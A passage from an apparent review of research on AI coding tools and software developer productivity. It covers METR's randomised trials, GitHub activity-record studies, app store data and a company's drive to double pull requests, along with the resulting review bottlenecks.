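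Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, a multiplier of 1.32. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, a multiplier of 1.25. The measured multiplier was 0.84, a slowdown. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and they expected time savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers' forecasts for single tasks correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they knew which tasks would be long but misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

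The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial greatly underestimated their gain from AI, so people do not always overrate these tools. The freelancers did one timed exercise, while METR's developers worked on multiple issues over weeks, and neither group could see how long the same work would have taken without AI.

METR's staff labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that met their standards. In those hours, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it, and doing nothing visible on screen. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

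### Why AI may have slowed them down

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first, the developers' optimism about AI, explains how a slowdown was possible when nobody had to use AI. Developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it, but someone who expects to save a quarter of their time has little reason to stop. Several also admitted to using AI more than was useful because they were in an experiment.

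Their expertise was another likely cause. AI slowed them more on tasks where they rated themselves experts and needed few reference materials. One maintainer of a specialised part of a project said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". The same tools could help a lot with unfamiliar work. A developer who had never used Git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) estimated that AI had saved three hours.

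The remaining three causes concern the AI's work on these particular projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them reported modifying the code they did accept. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded the work and did it by hand. The size of the projects also seems to have mattered, since developers described the tools making strange edits in unrelated files. Finally, maintainers know a lot that is not written down, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it.

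These causes are more speculative than the main result. METR warns that the trial was too small to test 21 explanations separately, and some of the evidence comes from interviews in which METR asked leading questions.

### Objections to the result

The developers may have had too little practice with Cursor, as only 44% of them had used it before. METR replies that it trained them, that those with earlier experience were slowed about as much, and that excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each person did made no clear difference. One developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor and worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the tool might speed up developers after long practice. After the paper came out, another developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and including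 them reduces the gain for developers with more than 50 hours of experience to about zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

The time measurements could also be wrong, so METR repeated its analysis in several ways to see whether the slowdown would go away.

| Change to the analysis | Slowdown with AI |
|---|---|
| None (main result) | 19% |
| Only developers who completed all their assigned tasks | 21% |
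| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings in place of reported times | 25% (24% with reported times for the same tasks) |
| Extreme assumptions about 27 tasks that were still awaiting review | 14% to 23% |

The recordings also showed only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 tasks, too few to matter much. Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, though this difference could be due to chance. But developers who said their tasks had grown with AI were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown. The work done with AI did not look worse, although correcting it after review took 15 minutes rather than 9.

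These checks can't make up for having only 16 developers. The interval's lower end was only a 2% slowdown, and the interval became somewhat wider when METR allowed for the chance that another 16 developers would have behaved differently. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the 24% time saving that developers expected, but much weaker evidence that AI slowed them down. METR estimates that AI made some of the developers faster.

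METR agrees with the objection that the projects were unusually mature. It claims only that early-2025 tools slowed experts on large projects they knew well, and says the result is consistent with big gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. It also expected better tools to change the result. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests.

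The worry about who took part is harder to answer. Developers who relied heavily on AI might have stayed away, since they would have had to give it up for half their tasks. METR heard no such complaint while recruiting, but after the trial one developer said they would probably not join another for that reason.

### The second trial and why METR distrusts it

By August 2025, when METR began its next trial, far more developers felt that way. The design was nearly the same, but the group was larger and more varied, with 10 of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new developers' projects tended to be smaller and less mature. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

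METR published its results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). With AI, time per task fell by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% fall to a 9% rise) and by 4% for new recruits (interval from a 15% fall to a 9% rise). As multipliers these are 1.22 and 1.04, and neither is clearly different from 1.

METR writes the first figure as a "speedup of -18%", meaning that the developers took 18% less time. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) apparently misread this as a slowdown, since it calls the returning developers' result "essentially unchanged" from the earlier 19% slowdown. Others announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) corrected them in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointing out that METR considers the data too compromised to give a reliable figure.

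The main reason is selection, because the trial was losing the tasks and developers with the most to gain from AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks, and one avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR also found that a growing share of developers refused to take part, or dropped out, rather than work without AI on half their tasks. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

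Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 2 hours by hand. AI shortens seven of them by 5 minutes each and cuts the other three to half an hour each. If the developer submits only those seven to the trial, the measured time saving is 4%. Across all ten, AI reduces 20 hours of work to a little under 15, a saving of 25% and a multiplier of 1.34.

Tasks that entered the trial also caused problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it unclear how many hours to count towards the task. Some said that the quality of the finished work, or the number of tests and amount of documentation in it, differed depending on whether they had used AI.

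METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the gain, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. It bases its judgement that they had got faster partly on conversations with the developers, and its first trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. The argument about selection has the same weakness, because developers kept back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most and may have been wrong about which those were.

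METR published its data, which allowed a blogger who writes as TFD to test this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates an overall speedup of 6% for all developers together. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the others. The developers' expectations thus seem to contain some information, and tasks with large expected gains are the ones most likely to be missing. The 60-minute cutoff is a weak point, because TFD chose it after trying several and finding that higher cutoffs gave larger differences. TFD also gives no measure of uncertainty.

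Gains varied more between developers than between tasks. TFD estimated a gain of 25% for the developer who gained most, using a model that pulls extreme individual results towards the average. To allow for selection, TFD also made a rough calculation that assumed half of the data was missing and that the missing half had larger gains, similar to the higher ones in the data. This gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a high answer and does not offer the figure as a best guess. The calculation cannot account for tasks like the 20-hour one that a developer kept out, because the data contains nothing comparable.

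The new recruits gained less from AI than the returning developers, even though their projects were smaller and newer. This fits poorly with METR's explanation for the earlier slowdown, which was that large, mature projects limited how much AI helped. However, the confidence intervals overlap too much for this to be strong evidence, and the new recruits may not have included the keenest AI users.

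### What could replace these trials

METR proposed six ways to continue. It could run shorter, more intense experiments, perhaps for higher pay, so that fewer people would drop out or hold back tasks. It could give developers fixed tasks again. It could randomise whole developers, so that each used AI for everything or for nothing. The other three proposals, which involve no random assignment of AI, are to study records of developers' activity, to ask better survey questions alongside studies of how people spend their time, and to keep testing which tasks agents can complete alone.

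The experimental options have the same weaknesses as earlier trials. If researchers fix the tasks, developers cannot hold any back, but the trial again measures a task that the researchers picked, as Peng and colleagues' did. Randomising developers instead of tasks also stops them from keeping single tasks out of the trial, but METR expects even more people to refuse, and the companies' Copilot trials show how many people this design needs. Microsoft's trial ended early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot. Copilot was an autocomplete tool then, and few developers who now hand whole tasks to an agent would agree to spend months without one.

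Higher pay might help, though the developer who did not want to repeat the first trial had been earning $150 an hour. Many researchers have turned to activity records instead. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), for example, follows Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's equivalent tool without a randomised comparison group.

### Trials of agents since early 2026

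The few recent experiments with coding agents mostly avoid the problem of refusal by using students, very short sessions or people from other fields. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website with either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that left them to write the code themselves or adapt general examples. The students with the agent were more productive but understood their code less well, as measured by questions about it and a follow-up task of extending it without the agent. Novices with the agent wrote code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. Both groups had AI, so the experiment measures the gain from an agent over a chatbot, which is not a productivity multiplier in the usual sense.

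Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) had reported a similar loss of understanding a few months earlier. Researchers randomly gave AI assistance to some of 52 developers, who then scored lower on a comprehension test unless they had used the AI to explain things rather than do the work. If such losses build up, they will distort later trials. If an engineer fixes six bugs a week with AI and four without it, a trial will find a multiplier of 1.5. If a year of relying on AI then reduces what the engineer can fix alone to three, a new trial will find a multiplier of 2, although the engineer still fixes six with AI. Becker and colleagues raised the same concern about developers with long experience of Cursor.

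In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers at a company worked on tasks with and without an agent over two days. Those with the agent did not complete more tasks, finish them faster or produce solutions that worked better. This surprised the researchers, who had shown in earlier work that a language model could perform key steps of these tasks. The agent did worst on the tasks that most resembled that earlier work. The researchers attribute the results mainly to the developers' inexperience with agents, and also to the difference between a clean benchmark and a real workplace. By the second day the gap in code quality had narrowed, but the gap in how well the solutions worked had mostly remained, and two days are too short to tell how far practice would have closed it.

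The largest recent trial with a coding agent, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), involved social scientists rather than software developers. Researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet taken up coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the comparison group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

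Anthropic avoided METR's problem by recruiting only people who did not yet use agents, since few of them would mind going without. But the trial leaves out early adopters, who may gain the most. The comparison group also had other AI tools, and 35% of that group used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given free access to Claude Code. The gaps for cleaning data and checking results were about as small. As in the Copilot trials, many people given access used it little. The 14% is therefore an average over users and non-users, and the gain for a researcher who took up the agent because of the trial could be several times larger.

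## From code written to software released

Studies of activity records do not require anyone to give up AI. GitHub has records of what millions of developers did each week before and after they adopted an AI tool. But developers choose when to adopt one, often at the start of a busy stretch, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect by including work they were about to do anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this. They followed more than 100,000 developers across the three generations of coding tools and measured their output at six stages, from lines of code to releases.

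### Finding a fair comparison

The researchers first worked out when each developer adopted each tool. Microsoft's confidential records gave them the dates for Copilot, and other tools leave traces in public code. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md when a session starts, so they dated its adoption to the first time a developer saved a change to such a file. Codex and GitHub's autonomous agent open pull requests that are easy to recognise. For autocomplete, the researchers used only people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, before chatbots became common.

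They then matched each adopter with a developer from exactly one year earlier. For example, someone who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025 was matched with someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024, had made about as many commits in the previous eleven weeks, and never visibly adopted any of the tools. The pull request shows that the match was also in an active period.

Drawing the comparison group from 2024 avoids two problems with a 2025 group. Many developers were using AI by 2025 without leaving a public trace, and including them would make the tools look weaker than they are. Developers who really had not adopted AI by then might also be less active than others, which would make the tools look stronger. The drawback is that anything else that made 2025 different from 2024 can be mistaken for an effect of AI. No such difference was visible in the eleven weeks before adoption,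 when adopters and their matches followed parallel trends at every stage.

The researchers divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's average before adoption, did the same for the matched developer, and took the difference as the gain. They rely on weeks 21 to 30 because people experiment a lot at first. Developers' own commits were 259% above normal in the week they took up an agent, and the gain later settled at 109%.

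These averages count every developer equally, however little they produce. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. This affects the results considerably, because the typical adopter of an agent had been making only two or three public commits a week.

### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

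The table gives the gain at each stage for each generation of tools. The last column shows the sum of the three gains, converted to a multiplier.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
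| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3x |

People who adopt an autonomous agent also use interactive agents about five times as much as before. To separate the two effects, the researchers credited autonomous agents with the work in pull requests those agents opened, and interactive agents with the rest. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases.

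The 17.3-fold rise in lines of code adds autocomplete gains among people who subscribed in 2022 to agent gains among people who adopted in 2025, so no group of developers achieved it. Adding the gains treats both as shares of the same starting output. If the 2025 adopters already used autocomplete, their starting output included that gain, and the gains should multiply. Lines of code would then rise about 49-fold, while the rise in releases would barely change, at 1.33-fold.

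Releases rose 20% overall, but the increase also varied widely by tool. Releases rose 29% for adopters of Claude Code and 38% for adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, but hardly at all for adopters of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether these differences come from the tools or from the people who choose them. Claude Code, for example, runs from a command line, which may attract more expert programmers.

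Better models seem to have increased the gains over time. Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The effect did not rise this way among early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study. The researchers conclude that model improvements matter more than practice, so the gains from agents may well be larger now.

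For a skilled engineer who codes all day, the averages are probably too high. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. When the researchers instead measured the change in raw counts separately for each tenth of developers, the most active tenth made only 12% more commits, and their lines of code and releases did not rise. These last figures may be too low, because the researchers capped extreme changes, and the largest changes in raw counts tend to come from the most active people. Still, both methods showed smaller gains for more active developers.

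### Would output have risen anyway?

Someone about to start a big project may adopt a new tool for it, while the person they are matched with, who opened a pull request a year earlier, may have had no such plans. To see how large this bias could be, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription with extra collaboration features) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run).

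Adopters of GitHub Pro and Docker became much more active for about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher among GitHub Pro adopters, which could be chance, and 23% higher among Docker adopters. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat the 23% as the most that bias could explain. Subtracting it from the 109% increase for interactive agents leaves 86%.

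The same subtraction removes a much larger share of the increase in releases. Releases rose 20% with interactive agents, 10% with autocomplete and 12% with Docker, which leaves about 8 percentage points for agents and nothing for autocomplete. Autocomplete's effect on lines of code also looks doubtful, since they rose 228% with autocomplete, 183% with Docker and 179% with GitHub Pro. The evidence is thus strong that agents raise coding activity, but fairly weak that any of these tools raised releases.

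The researchers also point out that their 36% rise in commits with autocomplete fits the Copilot trials at Microsoft and elsewhere, which Musolff and Demirer helped to run. But those trials found a 26% rise in pull requests, compared with 11% in the GitHub data. The trials' estimate was uncertain enough to include 11%, so the results are compatible but not close.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production in six layers, one for each stage in the table. The first layer is writing lines of code. At every later layer, developers combine the output of the previous layer with new work, such as checking that the files work together or deciding what belongs in a release. Autocomplete helps only with the first layer. Interactive agents also write whole files and help people prepare commits and pull requests, and autonomous agents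 produce pull requests on their own. None of the tools helps with the last two layers.

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by A, while the effort people put in at the next layer stays the same. If the two combine through a CES function, the next layer's output rises by the factor

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between work from the layer below and effort at this one, and θ measures how much this layer relies on the one below. If θ is 0.75, a 1% rise in work from below initially raises this layer's output by 0.75%. The result, G, becomes A for the next layer, and five rounds lead from lines of code to releases.

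The researchers estimated θ and σ from autocomplete alone, because agents enter at several layers and their contributions at each layer cannot be separated. They started with the measured rise in lines, a factor of 3.28, and searched for the values of θ and σ whose predicted gains came closest to the measured gains at the other five layers. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. For files, the formula gives [0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.54, a rise of 54%, compared with a measured rise of 51%.

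The shape of the decline identifies σ. At σ = 1, each layer passes on the same fraction of the log gain. Below 1, most of the loss comes at the first step, because code is plentiful and human effort is scarce. The next table compares the measured gains from autocomplete with the fitted model and with a version in which σ is 1 and θ is 0.61, the value that matches the measured gain in releases. The last column shows the measured gains for Docker.

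| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Model, σ = 0.25 | Model, σ = 1 | Docker, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +105% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +55% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +30% | +22% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +17% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +10% | +12% |

In the fitted model, if lines of code became unlimited and nothing else changed, files would rise by 59% and releases by less than 10%, which is about what autocomplete had already achieved. Interactive agents did better than that, so according to the model they must also help at later layers. When the researchers put the 8.4-fold rise in lines from interactive agents into the same formula, it gave only about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. They conclude that the bottleneck moves towards the release as tools take over more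 of the steps before it, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says that some of the remaining bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks", which better tools might also take over.

The elasticity of 0.25 is less reliable than the general idea. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. They fit two numbers to five gains, assume that both numbers are the same at every layer, and hold human effort fixed. But developers who save time on coding would probably spend some of it on review and releases. If so, part of the gain at later stages came from their extra effort, and the true elasticity is below 0.25.

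A more serious doubt concerns the drop from lines to files, which provides most of the information about σ. If one starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 with θ = 0.70 gives gains of 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% at the later stages, close to the measured 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. Line counts are also erratic. Before adopting autocomplete, developers in the sample changed a mean of about 42,000 lines a week and a median of about 2,200, presumably because a few people save huge generated files or datasets. Docker shows a similar steep first drop, from 183% to 68%, although it doesn't write code. Some of the drop may therefore come from quirks of line counts rather than from scarce human effort.

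### What the release count leaves out

For each week, the researchers listed the repositories a developer had worked on in the previous twelve weeks and counted how many of them published at least one release. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so if AI leads teams to put more into each release, the count will not reflect it. A project that already publishes every week cannot show any gain. A colleague's release also counts as much as the developer's own.

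The measure also excludes most developers. A percentage gain can't be calculated from a starting figure of zero, so the measure leaves out anyone whose projects had no release in the eleven weeks before adoption, including people who published software for the first time because of AI. Only about one in eight adoptions of an agent remains. Releases also take time, and the gain built up gradually over the 30 weeks that the researchers followed. The 1.3 figure may therefore understate the rise in finished software, although the comparison with Docker suggests that it overstates the effect of AI. It is unclear from these data which error is larger.

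All of these figures come from public repositories, and most company code is private. GitHub's internal data for November 2025 show that the researchers' method found only 24% of the people who used its autonomous agent, and that the other 76% used it only on private code. The people the method found did 73% of their agent work in public, so the records describe them fairly well but reveal little about engineers who work only on a company's private code.

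Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Their data came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and covered 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

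Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues that teams resolved, which happens once the code is in use, and the larger projects they completed. Both counts rose slightly, by amounts that could be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether issues had become bigger, they trained a model to predict how long each would take an engineer, and found no change in the predicted times. They attribute the shortfall to code review, which took longer after firms adopted agents.

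These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because a firm's average includes employees who rarely use the tools. Including them lowers the figures for both code and finished work, so it does not explain why code output rose while finished work hardly did. Both studies found that the gains shrink between writing code and delivering software to users. Because they used different data, methods and measures of finished work, together they support this claim better than either does alone.

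### More apps, but not more use

If developers finish more software, app stores should receive more new apps. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data on four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, new apps fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, but the rise began in 2024, before agents. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

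The researchers then added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months. They counted installations for Google Play and Chrome, and ratings for Apple's store, because Apple does not publish downloads. Total use was roughly flat on the two phone stores and kept falling for Chrome extensions. A larger share of new apps also found almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

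Demirer and colleagues conclude that consumers gained little. They argue that new hits or many small successes would have raised total use, and that new apps that merely suited people better than older ones would at least have found a modest audience. The last argument is weaker than the others because it relies on the share of new apps that found an audience, while the number of new apps was growing. The share of new Apple apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps would still rise if the number of new apps grew by more than half, and by April 2026 it had at least doubled. More apps than before may have found a small audience, even though a larger proportion failed to.

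The extra apps may get little use because they are worse, since AI lets people publish ideas that were not worth the effort before. Or they may be as good as the old ones but compete for attention that has not grown, since people find apps through search rankings and recommendations with limited room. The researchers cannot separate these two explanations. Three months is also a short time for people to discover an app by an unknown developer. Ratings and downloads are the study's only evidence of quality, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

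### A much smaller estimate

*Science* published a very different estimate a few months earlier. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of each developer's code AI had written, rather than when the developer adopted a tool, using more than 30 million commits made to Python projects between 2019 and 2024.

To do this, they trained a classifier, a program that distinguishes AI-written code from human-written code. The human examples were mainly functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description, so the two sets did the same jobs and differed mainly in who wrote them. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI function as more likely to be AI-written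 about 96% of the time. By the end of 2024, it attributed 29% of new Python functions by American developers to AI.

The researchers then compared each developer with the same person in other quarters, after removing changes common to everyone. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits, a multiplier of 1.036. The gain was 6.2% for senior developers. Early-career developers showed no clear gain, although newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their functions and the most experienced developers for 27%.

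The 3.6% gain is a tenth of the 36% that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete, but the 36% is the gain for someone who takes up a tool, while the 3.6% is the gain from a certain share of AI-written code. If AI had written all the code and the gain had grown in proportion, it would be about 12%, still only a third of the 36%.

Measurement error probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. The classifier makes mistakes, so a developer's measured AI share changes even when actual use does not. These false changes have no effect on output, and mixing them with real ones pulls the estimated effect towards zero. When Daniotti and colleagues corrected for this, their estimates rose substantially. Autocomplete subscribers in 2022 were also keen early users during a busy period, and Docker records suggest that such people would have become more active anyway. The Python data end before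 interactive agents spread, so they cannot be used to test the larger gains found for 2025.

The design has its own weakness, because developers may use more AI in quarters when they have more work. An earlier version of the paper, Daniotti and colleagues (2025), put the gain at 2.4% and warned that the method was not designed to establish cause and effect. As a check, it also looked at the years before AI coding tools, when any code that the classifier labelled as AI-written was a false alarm. The share of such code did not predict how much developers produced.

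The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on who benefits most: the least active developers gained most on GitHub as a whole, while the most senior gained most in the Python data. But activity is not the same as seniority, since an experienced engineer may rarely commit to public projects. There were also hints of larger gains for newer staff in the Copilot trials, so the evidence on who benefits most remains divided.

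Daniotti and colleagues estimate that the gain is worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the United States, which is 3.6% of the $637 billion to $1,063 billion they estimate the country spends annually on coding labour. This assumes that 3.6% more commits means 3.6% more value. In the GitHub records, a 36% rise in commits from autocomplete came with only a 10% rise in releases, so the true value could be much lower.

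## The problem of counting output

Counting commits or pull requests treats them all as equally valuable and leaves out any extra time the developer or colleagues spent on the result. Suppose an engineer goes from 20 merged pull requests a month to 40. If the 40 are worth three quarters as much on average as the old ones, output has risen by a factor of 1.5, not 2. If colleagues also spend time on them that could have produced the equivalent of 5 old pull requests, the team's net gain is equivalent to 25 old pull requests, compared with 20 before, a multiplier of 1.25. As with releases, the count can also be too low if each pull request contains more useful work than before.

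An O'Reilly essay cites a gap between code and releases, like the one on GitHub, in data from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests code. Activity on the service rose 59%, but activity on the main branch, the shared version of a project from which teams usually release software, fell 7% for the median team.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened next, using the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, had several hundred engineers and paid for Cursor and later Claude Code without limiting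 how much anyone used them. The paper therefore treats its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes months in which an engineer produced none, rose 2.31-fold. The 246 developers who were active throughout the period increased their output 2.3-fold, so newcomers do not explain the rise. Spending on Claude Code rose much faster, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the token cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

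The 2.09 ratio does not measure AI's productivity multiplier, even for pull requests. Some developers already used Cursor in early 2025, so the baseline included some AI use, and the ratio also includes the effects of any other changes at the company over the following year.

### Separating AI from everything else

He and colleagues dated each developer's first use of AI from the tools' own logs. Then, much as Demirer and colleagues did with their matched pairs, they subtracted the change in monthly pull requests among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same from the change for each adopter, a method called difference in differences. Comparing people with themselves matters because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted AI. Subtracting the colleagues' change removes the effect of holidays, or of the order itself, as long as both groups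 would otherwise have followed the same trend.

The researchers' preferred equation is

log y = α + β·A + γ·log(1 + C) + μ + ε,

where y is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, α is a constant for that developer and μ is a constant for that month. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 if not, C is the number of lines AI had written for the developer up to the month before, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. They estimated β at 0.11, which means that output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI. They estimated γ at 0.025, which adds roughly another 31% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Together these give a multiplier of 1.46, their main estimate. The table shows how much the result depends on the comparison.

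| Comparison | Multiplier on pull requests |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Each developer against their own past, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 |
| The same, with a separate constant for every month | 1.46 |
| Average over all months of AI use, with a separate constant for every month | 1.22 |
| Average, comparing adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 |

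Chance could explain either of the two lowest figures. They are low partly because they average in the early months, when developers had used AI very little. They also exclude the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as an effect of the date, although better AI tools may have helped everyone at once. The comparison group also included some AI use. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as made with AI. Counting them as users raised the average gain in the simplest version of He and colleagues' model from 42% to 51%.

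The growth in output with use is harder to interpret. Developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code, so high output may cause high use as well as the reverse. The models also improved over the same months. The researchers tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models by allowing for a jump in output after each of three model releases, and tested this with a fake release in August 2025, when no new model appeared. The fake release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so these data cannot separate the two.

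Managers' output rose most, by 86% in the simplest version of the model, probably because many had written little code before. Engineers' gains ranged from 27% in the lowest grade to 42% among senior staff, but that spread could be chance. Output differed more clearly by the age of the code, rising 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where the gain could also be chance. This fits METR's finding that early-2025 tools slowed experts on large, mature projects, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

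### Did the target distort the count?

A count that predicts output well may stop doing so once managers reward it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Engineers can reach a pull request target by splitting one change into three, choosing easy tasks or working longer hours.

He and colleagues looked for each of these. Splitting would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. When they sorted pull requests by title, new features per developer had grown 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, so the extra work was not mainly routine. The timing also counts against gaming, since output rose by only about 9% at the date of the order and then climbed as each developer adopted AI.

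More working time explains some of the rise. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the researchers calculate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Longer days could account for more. The time between a developer's first and last recorded activity of the day grew from 4.7 hours to 5.6, but extra pull requests add timestamps, which would lengthen that interval even if nobody worked longer.

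These checks do not settle whether developers padded their work, because padding also makes pull requests larger. Lines per pull request rose while files per pull request did not, which would also happen if AI simply wrote longer code for the same job. He and colleagues could not measure what the added lines accomplished. They say their checks are evidence against gaming but do not show the value of the code.

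One possible correction is to weight each pull request by the complexity of the change. DX, a company that sells software for measuring engineers' work, does this for more than 500 organisations. In *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, Reock reports that the median engineer's weighted output rose 37% in four quarters, from 1.42 pull requests a week to 1.94. Weighting makes it pointless to split a change into trivial pieces, but it could reward needlessly complicated solutions.

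Another correction is to divide the count by working time. Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* summarises research that did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers. In the weeks when they used Copilot most, engineers completed about 40% more pull requests per hour of active coding than in weeks without it, and the effect was strongest for changes to seven or more files. This measure removes the effect of longer coding hours, but it leaves out the time colleagues spend on review.

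### What reviewers paid

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the company coped by changing what counted as review.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
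| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of correction. The work labelled as AI-made may have been more complex, which could explain part of the delay.

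Delivery times rose, then recovered mainly because fewer pull requests waited for a careful review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

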